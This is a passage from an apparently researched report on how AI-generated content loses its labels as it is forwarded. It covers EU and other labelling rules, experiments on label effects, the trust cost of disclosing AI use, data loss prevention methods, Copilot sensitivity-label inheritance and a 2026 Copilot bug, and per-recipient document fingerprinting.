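Instagram has probably changed since then. Of the ten tools in the September test, three came from companies that Indicator had tested, and Instagram labelled all five of their files. If each file still had only a one in seven chance of getting a label, as in March, all five would get one about once in 17,000 tries. The files weren't independent, so the real odds are less extreme, but something must have changed. It could have been Instagram's checks, the marks that the AI tools add, or the way the files were uploaded.

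There is also some evidence that platforms now do more of the labelling themselves. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite an August 2025 study of TikTok accounts that mass-produced AI content, in which creators labelled 30% of the posts and TikTok only 1%, so nearly all the labels came from creators. A year later, creators had added only 37% of the labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on TikTok. The samples differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large shift.

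### Who must keep a mark alive

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the companies that make AI systems and the organizations that use them, but not on the people who pass the outputs on.

Article 50 requires "providers", the companies that develop AI systems and offer them under their own name, to mark AI-made text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. "Deployers", the organizations or professionals who use those systems, must visibly label deepfakes and AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

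These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. An amendment, the AI Omnibus, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Deployers had no such grace period, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in its guide *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026).

The grace period ended on schedule. A provider that fails to mark its output now risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Enforcement is only beginning, though. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), the EU was still drafting common technical standards for marking when the deadline passed, and the first national enforcement body to be fully set up, in Poland, had started work only on 28 October.

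The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how far these duties extend. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

| Who | Duty under the AI Act | Duty to keep the mark afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Mark the output and make it detectable | The mark must survive common changes, as far as technically feasible |
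| Organization using AI | Label deepfakes and some published text | Should take proportionate steps so that the intended audience sees the label |
| Private individual using AI | None | None |
| Platform that only distributes the content | None | "Strongly encouraged" to preserve marks and labels |
| Person who receives and forwards it | None | None |

The exemption for private individuals covers a large share of social media. The European Commission's examples of exempt uses include people making deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreading them on social media. An earlier draft was stricter. In one of its examples, according to Conventus Law, someone who shared a deepfake of a local mayor to criticize the mayor's policies could not rely on the exemption. The final list of exempt uses contains no such limit.

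The AI company still has to mark a private user's deepfake, but viewers can't see the mark. If the user adds no label, viewers will see one only if the platform reads the mark and displays a label. The September uploads suggest that this fails about a third of the time, even with the original file.

Under the guidelines, each new person who sees the content must get the information no later than their first exposure to it, so the tenth person in a forwarding chain has the same claim to a label as the first. But if the fifth person downloads the video and sends it on without the label, neither that person nor the platform that removed the metadata has broken a duty in the Act.

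A separate law, the Digital Services Act, partly fills this gap. It requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to elections and public security. Its list of possible measures includes "prominent markings" on realistic fake images, audio and video, but platforms may choose others. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that the Commission's 2024 guidance on election risks also recommends that labels stay on when people re-share the content. This is the closest the EU comes to a rule about later hops, but it is not binding and concerns only elections.

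Platforms' reports under the Digital Services Act do not show whether the platforms follow this advice. The law requires them to record moderation decisions in a public database, but users cannot search it for labelling decisions. Instagram tags some of its entries as "synthetic media", and in almost all of those cases it had removed the content or shown it to fewer people.

China puts more responsibility on platforms. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, studied the policies of 40 social media platforms in spring 2025. They describe China as the only country at that time with nationwide rules requiring labels on every kind of AI content circulating in public online spaces. China's labelling measures, which took effect in September 2025, require platforms to check uploaded files for a hidden label and add a visible one if they find it. The measures also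 forbid anyone to remove labels maliciously.

California's 2025 law AB 853 addresses the loss of metadata most directly. From January 2027, it is due to bar large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data from content where keeping it is technically feasible. The metadata loss that the September audit found on several platforms would then be legally risky in California, while the EU would still only encourage platforms to stop it.

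### Text, email and documents

These audits covered images and videos on public platforms, not written text, partly because researchers can see those posts but not other people's email. The police report in Birmingham, the invented court cases and the consultants' reports were all text, so labeling every fake video correctly would not have affected how they spread. Most of them passed through offices before anyone published them.

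The EU's rules cover text, but they require much less inside an organization. The European Commission says that AI summaries need a machine-readable mark, but not spelling corrections or translations. Some business software is exempt, but only if its output is strictly technical and stays within the company. Text needs a visible label only if it is published, and internal documents and private correspondence do not count as published, even when written for work.

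If the invented bus company were in the EU, the chatbot's provider would have to mark the summary of the driver's medical letters as AI-generated. The personnel officer and the depot manager would not break Article 50 by passing on its contents without a label.

Recipients may not be able to check for the machine-readable mark either. OpenAI and Anthropic have decided to limit who can use their text detectors, which is hard to reconcile with the guidelines' requirement that providers make detection available to the people who may see the content. The guidelines let companies rely on their own detection tools until a common standard exists, but this allowance does not cover who may use those tools.

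The guidelines list a consultant's AI-assisted advice to a client as an example of text that needs no visible label. If the client later publishes the advice, the duty to label may apply, but it is unclear who would have to comply. A business that commissions an advertisement without deciding how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. If the same reasoning applies to consultants' reports, the duty would fall on the consultant, who may not control how the client publishes the text.

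The rules are strictest about what counts as human review. An organization can publish AI text without a label only if someone with relevant knowledge has examined its substance and checked the facts. Correcting the grammar or giving a quick approval is not enough. A European ministry that used AI to write a policy and published it with invented references, as South Africa's government did with its draft policy, would struggle to claim this exception.

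## Experiments on how people respond to an AI label

Even a label that reaches the last reader in a chain may not change what that reader believes or passes on. Researchers usually test this by showing people the same post or article with and without a label. Most experiments on images and news find that labels make readers a little more doubtful, but there is less evidence that labels reduce their willingness to share. Readers also tend to think a label tells them whether the content is true, which leads to new mistakes.

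### Process labels and harm labels

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes process labels, such as "AI-generated", which describe how someone made the content, from harm labels, which warn that the content could mislead. An architect's realistic picture of an unbuilt house needs only a process label, while an old war photograph with a false date needs only a harm label.

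Their two experiments, with 7,579 Americans in total, used AI images that journalists or fact-checkers had flagged as misleading. Each person saw one social media post, either without a label or with one in a small banner below the image. They said how likely they were to share it, "like" it, comment on it or look for more information. After an unrelated task, they rated how much they believed the post's claim.

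In the October 2023 experiment, the "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for "manipulated" and 0.23 for "false". These are small effects. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person who saw the "AI-generated" label would be less convinced than a random person who saw no label about 54% of the time. If the label had no effect, this figure would be 50%.

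The December experiment systematically combined process and harm wording. Wittenberg and colleagues report the effects of the combined labels directly, and the approximate figures for the single labels follow from their other estimates.

| Label | Change in belief, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| AI-generated | About −0.23 |
| Edited or digitally altered | About −0.17 |
| Could mislead people | About −0.21 |
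| AI-generated and could mislead people | −0.34 |
| Altered and could mislead people | −0.28 |

The combined labels had larger effects than the single ones, but smaller than the single labels' effects added together, probably because people already took "AI-generated" as a hint that the post was misleading. On average, people said every label helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true, although a process label gives no information about that.

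The "AI-generated" label had little effect on people's stated willingness to share. The estimated change was −0.04 standard deviations in October and −0.07 in December, and neither was statistically significant. Together, the two estimates are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 0.14 standard deviations to a tiny increase. In October, the three labels that did not mention AI all made people less willing to share.

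A likely reason belief fell more than sharing is that people also share posts because they find them funny or personally relevant. Some respondents said they hadn't noticed the banner at first, but this can't explain the difference, because the same people answered both questions. In a forwarding chain, a label like this would leave the branching number roughly unchanged, so the picture would reach about as many people as before, though those who saw the label would be slightly more doubtful.

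### Labels on news and arguments

In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) tested how 3,861 British adults responded to an AI label on text. The participants came from a random sample of addresses, whereas many such studies rely on people who sign up to take surveys. In mid-2024 they read an article, laid out like a BBC news page, about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. For half of them, the article ended with an AI icon and a sentence attributing the report to ChatGPT.

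The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and interest in learning more about the policy by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. It did not detectably change support for the policy or general concern about misinformation. The researchers did not ask about sharing.

The label had less effect on the half of participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, which mentioned that news organizations had started using it. The reported results imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points among people who had not read the explanation and about 0.08 among those who had. Unfamiliarity therefore seems to account for part of the effect. At the time, only 58% of the British public had heard of ChatGPT, so the same label might well have less effect today.

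Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, found that the label had even less effect. In July 2024 they gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. On average, the arguments raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

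The AI label did not significantly change this increase in support, the argument's perceived accuracy or people's willingness to share it. People had noticed the label, since 94.6% of those who saw it believed AI was the author. But the experiment could have missed a small effect. Compared with no label, the AI label could plausibly have reduced the increase in support by up to 1.7 points, or nearly a fifth.

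The study's label called the AI an expert, which ordinary labels don't do, and the researchers had corrected any factual errors in the text. Both choices made the label less likely to put people off. The result is therefore good evidence that a label won't stop a competent argument from persuading people, but weaker evidence about false ones. Labels may have had more effect in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments because a picture of an event stops being evidence once a viewer learns that AI made it, whereas readers can still judge an argument by its reasons.

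Other experiments on text have found mixed effects on persuasion. According to the review *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), Teigen and colleagues found that people considered arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI than from a human, especially a human expert. Böhm and colleagues found that people thought an AI source less competent but were just as willing to use or share its advice.

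Altay and Gilardi's experiment on headlines is an exception to the other findings on sharing. As Wittenberg and colleagues describe it, an "AI-generated" label made people less likely to think headlines were accurate and less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true. Readers assumed that AI had produced the whole story. A brief AI label on an office report could mislead readers in the same way if a chatbot had only corrected the grammar.

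### False claims without a label

An ideal label would make people doubt false claims without changing their belief in true ones. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested whether AI labels do this with 1,354 people in the EU and the United States. Each person judged 24 social media posts that paired true and false claims with AI and human-made images in equal numbers. One group saw no labels, one saw a label on every AI image, and one saw incorrect labelling on a third of the posts.

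The table compares the group without labels to the other two groups combined. The percentages are approximate because they are calculated from the published regression results.

| Claim | Image | Change in the odds of a correct judgment |
|---|---|---|
| False | AI | Up about 24% |
| True | AI | Down about 20% |
| False | Human-made | Down about 14% |
| True | Human-made | No clear change |

The labels had their intended effect on false claims with AI images, which people correctly rejected 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. But when labels were used, people also doubted more of the true claims with AI images and believed more of the false claims with human-made ones. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. On a scale where zero means guessing, their average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a difference that was only just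 statistically significant.

The extra doubt about true claims may matter more in offices than on social media. Höltervennhoff and colleagues could not find enough true posts with realistic AI images, so they rewrote the captions of false ones to make them true. At work, accurate AI text is common, and a reader who discounts a correct summary because of its label may make a bad decision.

The increased belief in false claims with human-made images resembles the implied truth effect, which Pennycook and colleagues described in 2020. When some posts have a warning that they are false, people trust the others more, because they assume that somebody has checked those and found nothing wrong. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that AI labels may work the same way, but they also consider the simpler explanation that the labels distract people from older kinds of deception. Altay and Gilardi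 found no such effect on unlabelled headlines, so it may depend on the type of content.

When AI content loses its label as people pass it on, the implied truth effect can make that content itself more believable, because a reader can't distinguish an AI picture that has lost its label from a picture that never needed one. Höltervennhoff and colleagues' regression implies that the labels raised a typical participant's belief in false claims with human-made images by about three percentage points, which is about as much as a label lowered belief in false claims with AI images.

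Suppose readers' belief in a false AI picture falls by 2.8 points when they see its label and rises by 3.2 points when the label has been lost. Labelling then reduces average belief only while more than 53% of copies still have the label. If 80% of labels survive each hop, as in the earlier example, the share falls to about 51% at the third hop. From then on, readers would believe the picture slightly more, on average, than if nobody had labelled anything. The estimates are too rough to identify the exact hop, but they show that a label that often disappears can do more harm than good further down the chain.

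This can happen only where readers expect to see labels. In an office where hardly anyone mentions AI, readers infer nothing from a missing label. If an employer required labels but did not enforce the rule, staff might come to assume unlabelled documents were human work.

Li and Yang (2024), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy*, report a more direct way for labels to backfire. They compared 400 people in China who saw AI labels with 400 who did not. The labels had no significant overall effect on perceived accuracy, credibility or willingness to share, but they slightly increased willingness to share inaccurate posts. Li and Yang also conclude that the labels made misinformation seem slightly more accurate. The evidence for this is weaker, because in their summary of results, the labels' effect differed significantly between accurate and inaccurate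 posts only for sharing. An AI label may increase some readers' trust because, as Gallegos and colleagues point out, people can associate AI with expertise.

### What disclosure costs the sender

An AI label also affects what readers think of the person who sent the text. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how disclosing AI use affects trust. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), a University of Arizona article about the work, says that more than 5,000 people took part and disclosure reduced trust in every experiment. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

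Schilke and Reimann looked for conditions under which disclosing AI use would not reduce trust. Trust still fell when the disclosure was worded more gently, such as by saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed its output. It also fell among people who knew AI well and used it often. LeeYouk and Karahalios (2026) note in *Unspectacular Feed* that making disclosure mandatory did not prevent the loss of trust either.

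In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann proposed that disclosing AI use lowers trust because people still expect humans to do certain work. When someone admits to using AI, others see the work as less normal, then the person as less committed to the job, and finally as less authentic. An experiment and a replication supported this sequence. If this explanation is right, proof that the work is accurate would not fully restore trust, because readers also care whether the sender made an effort.

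The trust people lose by disclosing AI use gives them a reason to hide it, but in Schilke and Reimann's experiments, trust fell furthest when a third party exposed the person. For a sender who cares only about trust, the better choice therefore depends on how likely exposure is. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, hiding AI use loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one half, as it probably is for well-written text.

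In *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), Long and colleagues tested public health messages on 1,500 people. When the messages were of professional quality and nobody disclosed the AI use, readers did not suspect it. Disclosing it at the start made a message less credible, and readers retained 17% less of the information. But the organization behind the message lost more credibility if people discovered the AI use later. Early disclosure thus protects an organization that expects someone to find out, even though it weakens the message.

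A forwarder faces a somewhat different choice from the person who prompted the AI. Suppose the bus company's depot manager had guessed that the personnel officer's email came from a chatbot. Adding "AI-generated" to his briefing would have exposed her, and exposure reduces trust in a person more than any other outcome. Most people would hesitate to do that to a colleague. So if the first sender leaves out the label, later senders are unlikely to add it, even if they suspect that AI wrote the text. The available experiments do not test this, because they measure trust in someone who used AI, not in someone who passed on another person's AI text.

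Some people also leave out labels because they think their use of AI is too minor to mention. LeeYouk and Karahalios interviewed a creator of financial content who had not disclosed using AI to extend images to fit a page. The creator worried that viewers would assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past it. This is only one person's account, but it matches the assumption Altay and Gilardi found among readers of headlines.

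Explaining exactly what the AI did may not solve this problem. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) studied 40 readers of news articles, who saw either no disclosure, a single line or a detailed account of how AI was involved. Trust fell only with the detailed account, although about two thirds of the readers said they preferred it. The sample was too small to rule out a slight drop in trust from the single line, particularly as even brief, reassuring statements reduced trust in Schilke and Reimann's experiments.

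### Whether a label makes people check

A label that makes people slightly less sure of a claim may make little difference at work. The label in Wang and colleagues' experiment reduced perceived accuracy by about 4% of the scale. If a West Midlands officer had felt that much less sure of the invented football match, the match would probably have stayed in the report. A label would have prevented the error only if it had led somebody to check the fixture list.

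Some experiments come close to measuring this, but their results conflict. In Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, the "AI-generated" label did not change people's interest in looking for more information, and the "altered" label reduced it. Wang and colleagues also found that a label made people less interested in learning about the policy. Readers may feel that AI content isn't worth investigating. But the readers in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* checked an article's sources more often when it disclosed AI use, even in a single line. In interviews, they said they did this mainly because the topic interested them, and secondarily because of doubts about trust.

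The last result is the most relevant to offices because the researchers observed what readers did, while most of the other experiments asked people what they believed or intended to do. People may share differently in practice, especially when they are scrolling quickly and barely see the label. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a study by Papakyriakopoulos and Goodman of real warning labels on Twitter. It found that the labels had no overall effect on how people interacted with posts, though well-explained warnings could reduce interaction. Those labels warned about misinformation, so the result may not apply to AI labels.

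Almost all these experiments also used news, images or public messages with nothing at stake for the reader. An employee usually knows who sent a document and needs it to finish a task. An employee who will be blamed for an error has more reason to check a labelled summary than a stranger online, but one with ten minutes before a meeting may forward it unchecked. The rota planner might have taken the driver off the rota even after seeing an AI label, because keeping an unfit driver at work would have seemed the greater risk.

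## Data loss prevention and recipient-specific marks for sensitive documents

Unlike an AI label or a watermark, data loss prevention (DLP) software might have kept the bus driver's medical details from the rota planner, if it had recognized them in the depot manager's briefing. Recognizing sensitive content is the hard part of DLP, and it gets harder once an AI assistant has reworded the source. Recipient-specific marks help a document's owner work out afterwards whose copy leaked, but they do not stop the document from leaving.

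### How the software recognizes sensitive content

Some sensitive data has a fixed pattern. Payment card numbers usually have 16 digits, but so do many order numbers, so the software also calculates a checksum. It doubles every second digit, starting with the second from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. A valid card number gives a multiple of 10. The test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives 30, and changing any single digit would make it fail. The checksum removes about 90% of accidental matches.

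Exact matching compares a message with a table of the organization's real records. A nine-digit number in an email could mean many things, but if it matches a driver's payroll number and his surname appears beside it, the email is probably about him. A Guide to Cloud, a study site for Microsoft's exams, explains that in Microsoft's version the organization uploads only hashes of the records. Hashing alone doesn't protect short numbers well, because an attacker who obtained the hashes could hash all one billion nine-digit numbers and look for matches. Adding a secret value to each record before hashing prevents this.

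Neither method helps with a memo that contains no telltale numbers, but an organization can fingerprint the memo instead. *Content-based data leakage detection using extended fingerprinting* (Shapira, Shapira and Shabtai, 2013) describes the classic technique. The software splits a confidential document into overlapping sequences of, say, three words and stores a hash of each. It does the same to every outgoing message and counts the matches. A paragraph copied into a long email still produces matches, but so does harmless text that both documents contain. In the paper's example, an invitation to play poker has the same signature block as a confidential email, which could be enough to raise an alarm.

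Microsoft's data-protection software, Purview, uses fingerprints mainly for forms. For instance, an organization uploads a blank patent application, and the software looks for filled-in copies. According to Microsoft, administrators can choose how much of the text must match, from 30% to 90%. This works better for forms that are used repeatedly, such as a personnel department's sickness form, than for one-off memos.

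Classifiers trained on examples of confidential and ordinary documents can flag a new document that nobody has fingerprinted. According to Shapira and colleagues, these classifiers need many examples, raise many false alarms, and can miss a confidential paragraph inside a long harmless document.

Companies often combine methods. In *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026) describe how their employer, PayPal, checks some of the prompts that its staff and applications send to outside AI models. PayPal uses both pattern rules and a trained model that considers the surrounding words, because the same date can be harmless in one sentence and sensitive in another. Depending on the use, the system blocks the prompt, masks the sensitive parts, or replaces them with realistic substitutes. Masking can make a task impossible, such as applying an age limit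 when the date of birth is hidden.

When PayPal's system uses substitutes, it restores the original values in the answer before the employee sees it. The AI company never receives the values that the system detected, but the employee can still forward them to a colleague. Sasidharan and colleagues say that detection is imperfect and that the system reduces exposure but does not guarantee that nothing sensitive gets out. Their description gives no error rates.

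Sensitivity labels let DLP software identify a sensitive file without interpreting its contents. A person or an automatic rule attaches a tag such as "Confidential" to the file, and the software reads the tag. This works even for a drawing or an ordinary-looking memo, provided the label is correct and stays attached.

### One confidential memo and its summary

Suppose a director of the bus company writes a memo, labels it Confidential, and includes this sentence:

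> We can lower our bid for the hospital route to £2.3 million if drivers accept later shifts.

A manager asks an AI assistant for the main point and gets:

> Hospital route: bid could fall to £2.3 million, provided drivers agree to later shifts.

A rival bidder would learn as much from the summary as from the original. An exact copy would match all 15 of the original's three-word sequences, but the summary matches only one, "to £2.3 million", so a rule that required even a 30% match would miss it. No pattern or checksum applies, and a bid price is unlikely to be in a table of staff or customers.

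Shapira and colleagues measured how much rewriting weakens fingerprints. They treated 377 passages as confidential and tried to distinguish human rewrites of them from 2,659 rewrites of other passages. Fingerprinting had identified copied and lightly edited documents perfectly, but it did much worse on the rewrites.

The table gives each method's AUC, the measure used earlier for watermark detectors, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column is a rough conversion that again assumes bell curves of equal width.

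| Fingerprint | AUC | Rewrites found if 1% of other passages raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Two-word sequences | 0.92 | About 38% |
| Three-word sequences | 0.85 | About 19% |
| Four-word sequences | 0.78 | About 10% |
| Shapira and colleagues' method | 0.99 | About 79% |

The method also uses sequences that skip over words, and it sorts the words in each sequence alphabetically, so an inserted adjective or a change of word order is less likely to prevent a match. It ignores sequences that appear in non-confidential documents. But the best version stored about 46 times as many hashes as two-word fingerprinting for the same amount of text, and ran at an eighth of the speed.

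An easier test in the same paper is less convincing. Software was supposed to replace every third word with a synonym, yet ordinary three-word fingerprints still achieved an AUC of 0.99. Replacing every third word would have changed every three-word sequence, so the software probably found no synonym for many of the words. The test may therefore be weak evidence about thorough rewording.

Even the human rewrites kept the content of the whole passage, so they were easier to match than a summary would be. Software that compares meanings instead of words should do better than these 2013 methods, but it would also tend to flag harmless documents on the same subject.

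An organization can test whether its data loss prevention rules still detect sensitive information in a confidential file after an AI has summarized it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Test a File Against DLP Sensitive Information Types* (2026) describes a Purview feature that checks an uploaded file of up to 2.5 MB against every sensitive information type defined in Purview. An administrator could run the original file through it, then the summary, and compare the matches.

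### When a summary inherits the label

If the software can't recognize the summary's wording, protection depends largely on whether the summary receives the memo's label. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs, often gives the summary that label. The table is based on Microsoft's training material and a Microsoft list of exceptions.

| Situation | Result |
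|---|---|
| Copilot creates content in Word, PowerPoint or Outlook from a labelled file | The new content inherits the label |
| The sources have different labels | The highest-priority label applies |
| The new document already has a lower-priority label, even one set by hand | The inherited label replaces it |
| Copilot cannot apply the label, for example because the document is read-only | Copilot does not add the text |
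| The source is a labelled Teams chat or meeting discussion | No inheritance |
| The team or site has a label but the file itself does not | No inheritance |
| Another organization applied the label | Copilot cannot read it |

The last row matters for longer chains. If a client labels a report and sends it to a consultant, the consultant's Copilot will not recognize the label when it summarizes the report.

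Whether a label stays with the text also depends on what the user does. If the bus company's manager asks Copilot to write a Word briefing based on the memo, the briefing should inherit "Confidential". But Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels* explains that labels do not apply directly to prompts or responses, so the manager could copy the sentence from a chat answer into a text message without the label. People can also change an inherited label. In Copilot Cowork, a version for longer tasks, Microsoft says they can always replace it, and can remove it unless their organization makes labels mandatory.

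Some of these protections are recent or optional. In July 2026, the Collab365 Spaces notice *Copilot-generated files now inherit sensitivity labels* advised teams to generate a low-risk test file and check that its label had carried over. Microsoft's *Sensitivity label inheritance for Teams meeting artifacts* tells administrators to switch on inheritance for files produced by a Teams meeting. Companies that build their own AI agents must make the same decisions, and Microsoft warns that each development team will make them differently without a clear requirement.

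Encryption gives firmer protection than a label alone. It can let someone read a document but not copy from it, and Copilot will then only provide a link. But in most cases Copilot checks the rights of the person asking, not of everyone who will see the answer. Microsoft acknowledges that Channel Agent, an assistant that answers questions in a Teams channel, may summarize a file that some members of the channel have no permission to open. The company warns the person asking and lets administrators turn the agent off, but a DLP rule can't stop the agent from summarizing labelled files. One question from an authorized employee can therefore reveal confidential content to a dozen unauthorized ones without anyone deciding to forward it.

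### The Copilot failure of early 2026

Organizations can also use DLP rules to keep labelled material out of Copilot's answers. In early 2026 several news sites reported that Copilot had summarized confidential emails despite such rules. Microsoft confirmed the failure. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* quotes the company's advisory, which said that Copilot Chat was "incorrectly" processing messages with a confidential label.

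Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) gives the fullest account. Customers reported the problem on 21 January. In an advisory dated 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot use items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. By 10 February it was rolling out a fix. The article also reports its own test, run after the fix had arrived, in which Copilot was asked about a labelled message on an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot found the email but refused to disclose what was in it. The test shows how the rule should work but does not reproduce the fault.

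TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026) lists legal memos and health information among the material involved and reports that Britain's National Health Service flagged the fault internally. Office email plausibly contains such material, but Microsoft had not disclosed how many organizations were affected.

Microsoft told Windows Report, in a statement published in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*, that the emails were the user's own drafts and sent messages, and that the fault gave nobody access to information they were not already allowed to see. Microsoft also said that its data protection policies "remained intact". That is true only in the narrow sense that the rules still existed, because Copilot was not following them in two folders.

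The incident could still have led users to forward confidential information by accident. A refusal from Copilot reminds the user that an email is confidential. Without that reminder, someone could ask for a project update, receive a paragraph based partly on a confidential email, and paste it into a message to a wider group. Encryption would not necessarily have prevented this, since Microsoft says Copilot can always return content that the user personally encrypted.

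PayPal's system doesn't send a prompt if the DLP check on it fails to finish. This sensibly protects against a crashed check, but it would not catch a fault like Copilot's if the code left out a folder. Finding that kind of fault requires testing each place where confidential material is kept. Office 365 for IT Pros points out that Sent Items was an obvious place to test.

### Why most DLP alerts can be false

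Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts when real violations are rare. Suppose an organization sends 100,000 messages a day, 100 of which break its rules. A detector that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of other messages would produce 95 true alerts and 999 false ones, so only 8.7% of its alerts would be real.

| Violations detected | Other messages flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
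|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | About 100 | 49% |
| 19% | 1% | 19 | 999 | 1.9% |

The last row shows what the result would be if every violation were a reworded passage and the detector did only as well as three-word fingerprints did in the estimate above.

Spending three minutes on each of the 1,094 alerts would take staff almost 55 hours a day, the work of about seven people. An organization can instead warn the sender and let them decide whether to send the document. Microsoft's DLP rules can let senders override a warning if they give a business reason. But with more than ten false warnings for every true one, many senders will probably learn to type a reason without thinking.

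Microsoft advises administrators to raise the matching threshold when fingerprints produce too many false alarms and to lower it when they miss too much. Either change reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and a higher threshold would make reworded text even harder to catch.

An independent benchmark for a related task, *OrgForge-IT* (2026), shows that a summary score can hide a high false-alarm rate. It tests whether language models can spot employees who pose a threat to a simulated company. Two models had the same F1 score of 0.80, which combines the share of threats a model finds with the share of its accusations that are right. But one model had a false-alarm rate of 2.1% on normal behavior and referred three people for investigation, while the other had a rate of 81.3% and referred 41. Buyers of DLP software should ask for the false-alarm rate on ordinary messages, preferably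 measured on their own messages.

### Following the copies instead of the words

Data lineage software records where a file's contents go. When the bus company's manager opens the confidential memo, the software on the computer logs the event. It adds a link when the manager pastes a passage into an AI assistant, another when the assistant answers, and another when the manager copies the answer into an email. These links connect the email to the memo even though the two share only one three-word sequence.

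This is close to what is needed to trace a forwarding chain, because the record survives rewording and, unlike a label, shows the route. But the software has to observe every step. If the manager photographs the screen, reads the figure out over the phone, or retypes it on a personal laptop, the record stops. It usually also stops when the information leaves the organization, because the next company runs its own systems.

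Gaps can occur even within one company's products. Microsoft says that audit records for Copilot Cowork can include the stored files it consulted and their labels, which would link a summary to its sources. But Microsoft says the audit log for Copilot in Teams does not capture the use of a meeting transcript, so a summary based on what somebody said in a meeting could have no recorded source.

Lineage can also link documents that share nothing sensitive. The record is the same whether the manager copied the bid price from the memo or only the company's address. Label inheritance has a similar weakness, because a new document takes the most restrictive label among its sources. Suppose 10% of files are confidential and each new document draws on five files at random. About 41% of the new documents will have a confidential source. If each document in the next round draws on five of those, about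 93% will be descended from something confidential. Real documents draw on related sources, so labels would spread less evenly, but a company that restricted every descendant would soon restrict most of its work. Staff would then have good reason to remove labels, including those on documents that do contain sensitive information.

Lineage is more useful when combined with a content check. The software could look for the bid price only in documents derived from the memo, which would produce fewer false alarms than searching every email for "£2.3 million".

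### A different copy for each reader

A sender can mark each recipient's copy of a text by varying the wording, such as writing "begin" in one copy and "start" in another. Ten such places with two wordings each give $2^{10}$, or 1,024, different copies. The sender records who received which version, so if a complete copy appears in a newspaper, the ten wordings identify its recipient.

A short extract leaves more possible recipients. If the newspaper quotes a paragraph with three of the ten places, 128 of the 1,024 copies match it. An AI summary may remove all the marks because it rewords the text. Marks in the layout or spacing are even more fragile because they disappear when someone copies the plain text.

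A sender could make the mark survive a summary by changing a fact, for example by giving each recipient a slightly different budget figure. That would put deliberate errors into an official document, and honest recipients would forward them. This makes the method a poor choice for an organization that is trying to stop false information from spreading.

Matching a leaked document to one recipient's copy doesn't prove that the recipient leaked it. A colleague may have picked it up from a printer, an assistant may have had access to the mailbox, or the recipient may have forwarded it to someone who was allowed to see it.

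### When recipients compare copies

Two recipients who compare their copies can find many of the marks. In the table, 0 and 1 stand for the two wordings at each place.

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First recipient | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second recipient | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

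The two copies differ at five places, as two random copies would on average. The recipients can't see the other five marks, because their wording there is identical. But at each place where the copies differ, the recipients can choose either version, which gives 32 possible copies. Two of those are their own, and the other 30 belong to other people if the sender has used all 1,024 versions. The mixed copy in the table would lead the sender to accuse somebody who had done nothing.

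Boneh and Shaw, in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, designed codes to prevent this. Blayer and Tassa, in *Improved Versions of Tardos' Fingerprinting Scheme*, set out the basic version, shown here for four people. Each block stands for many places in the document. The sender scatters these places at random so that recipients can't tell which block a place belongs to.

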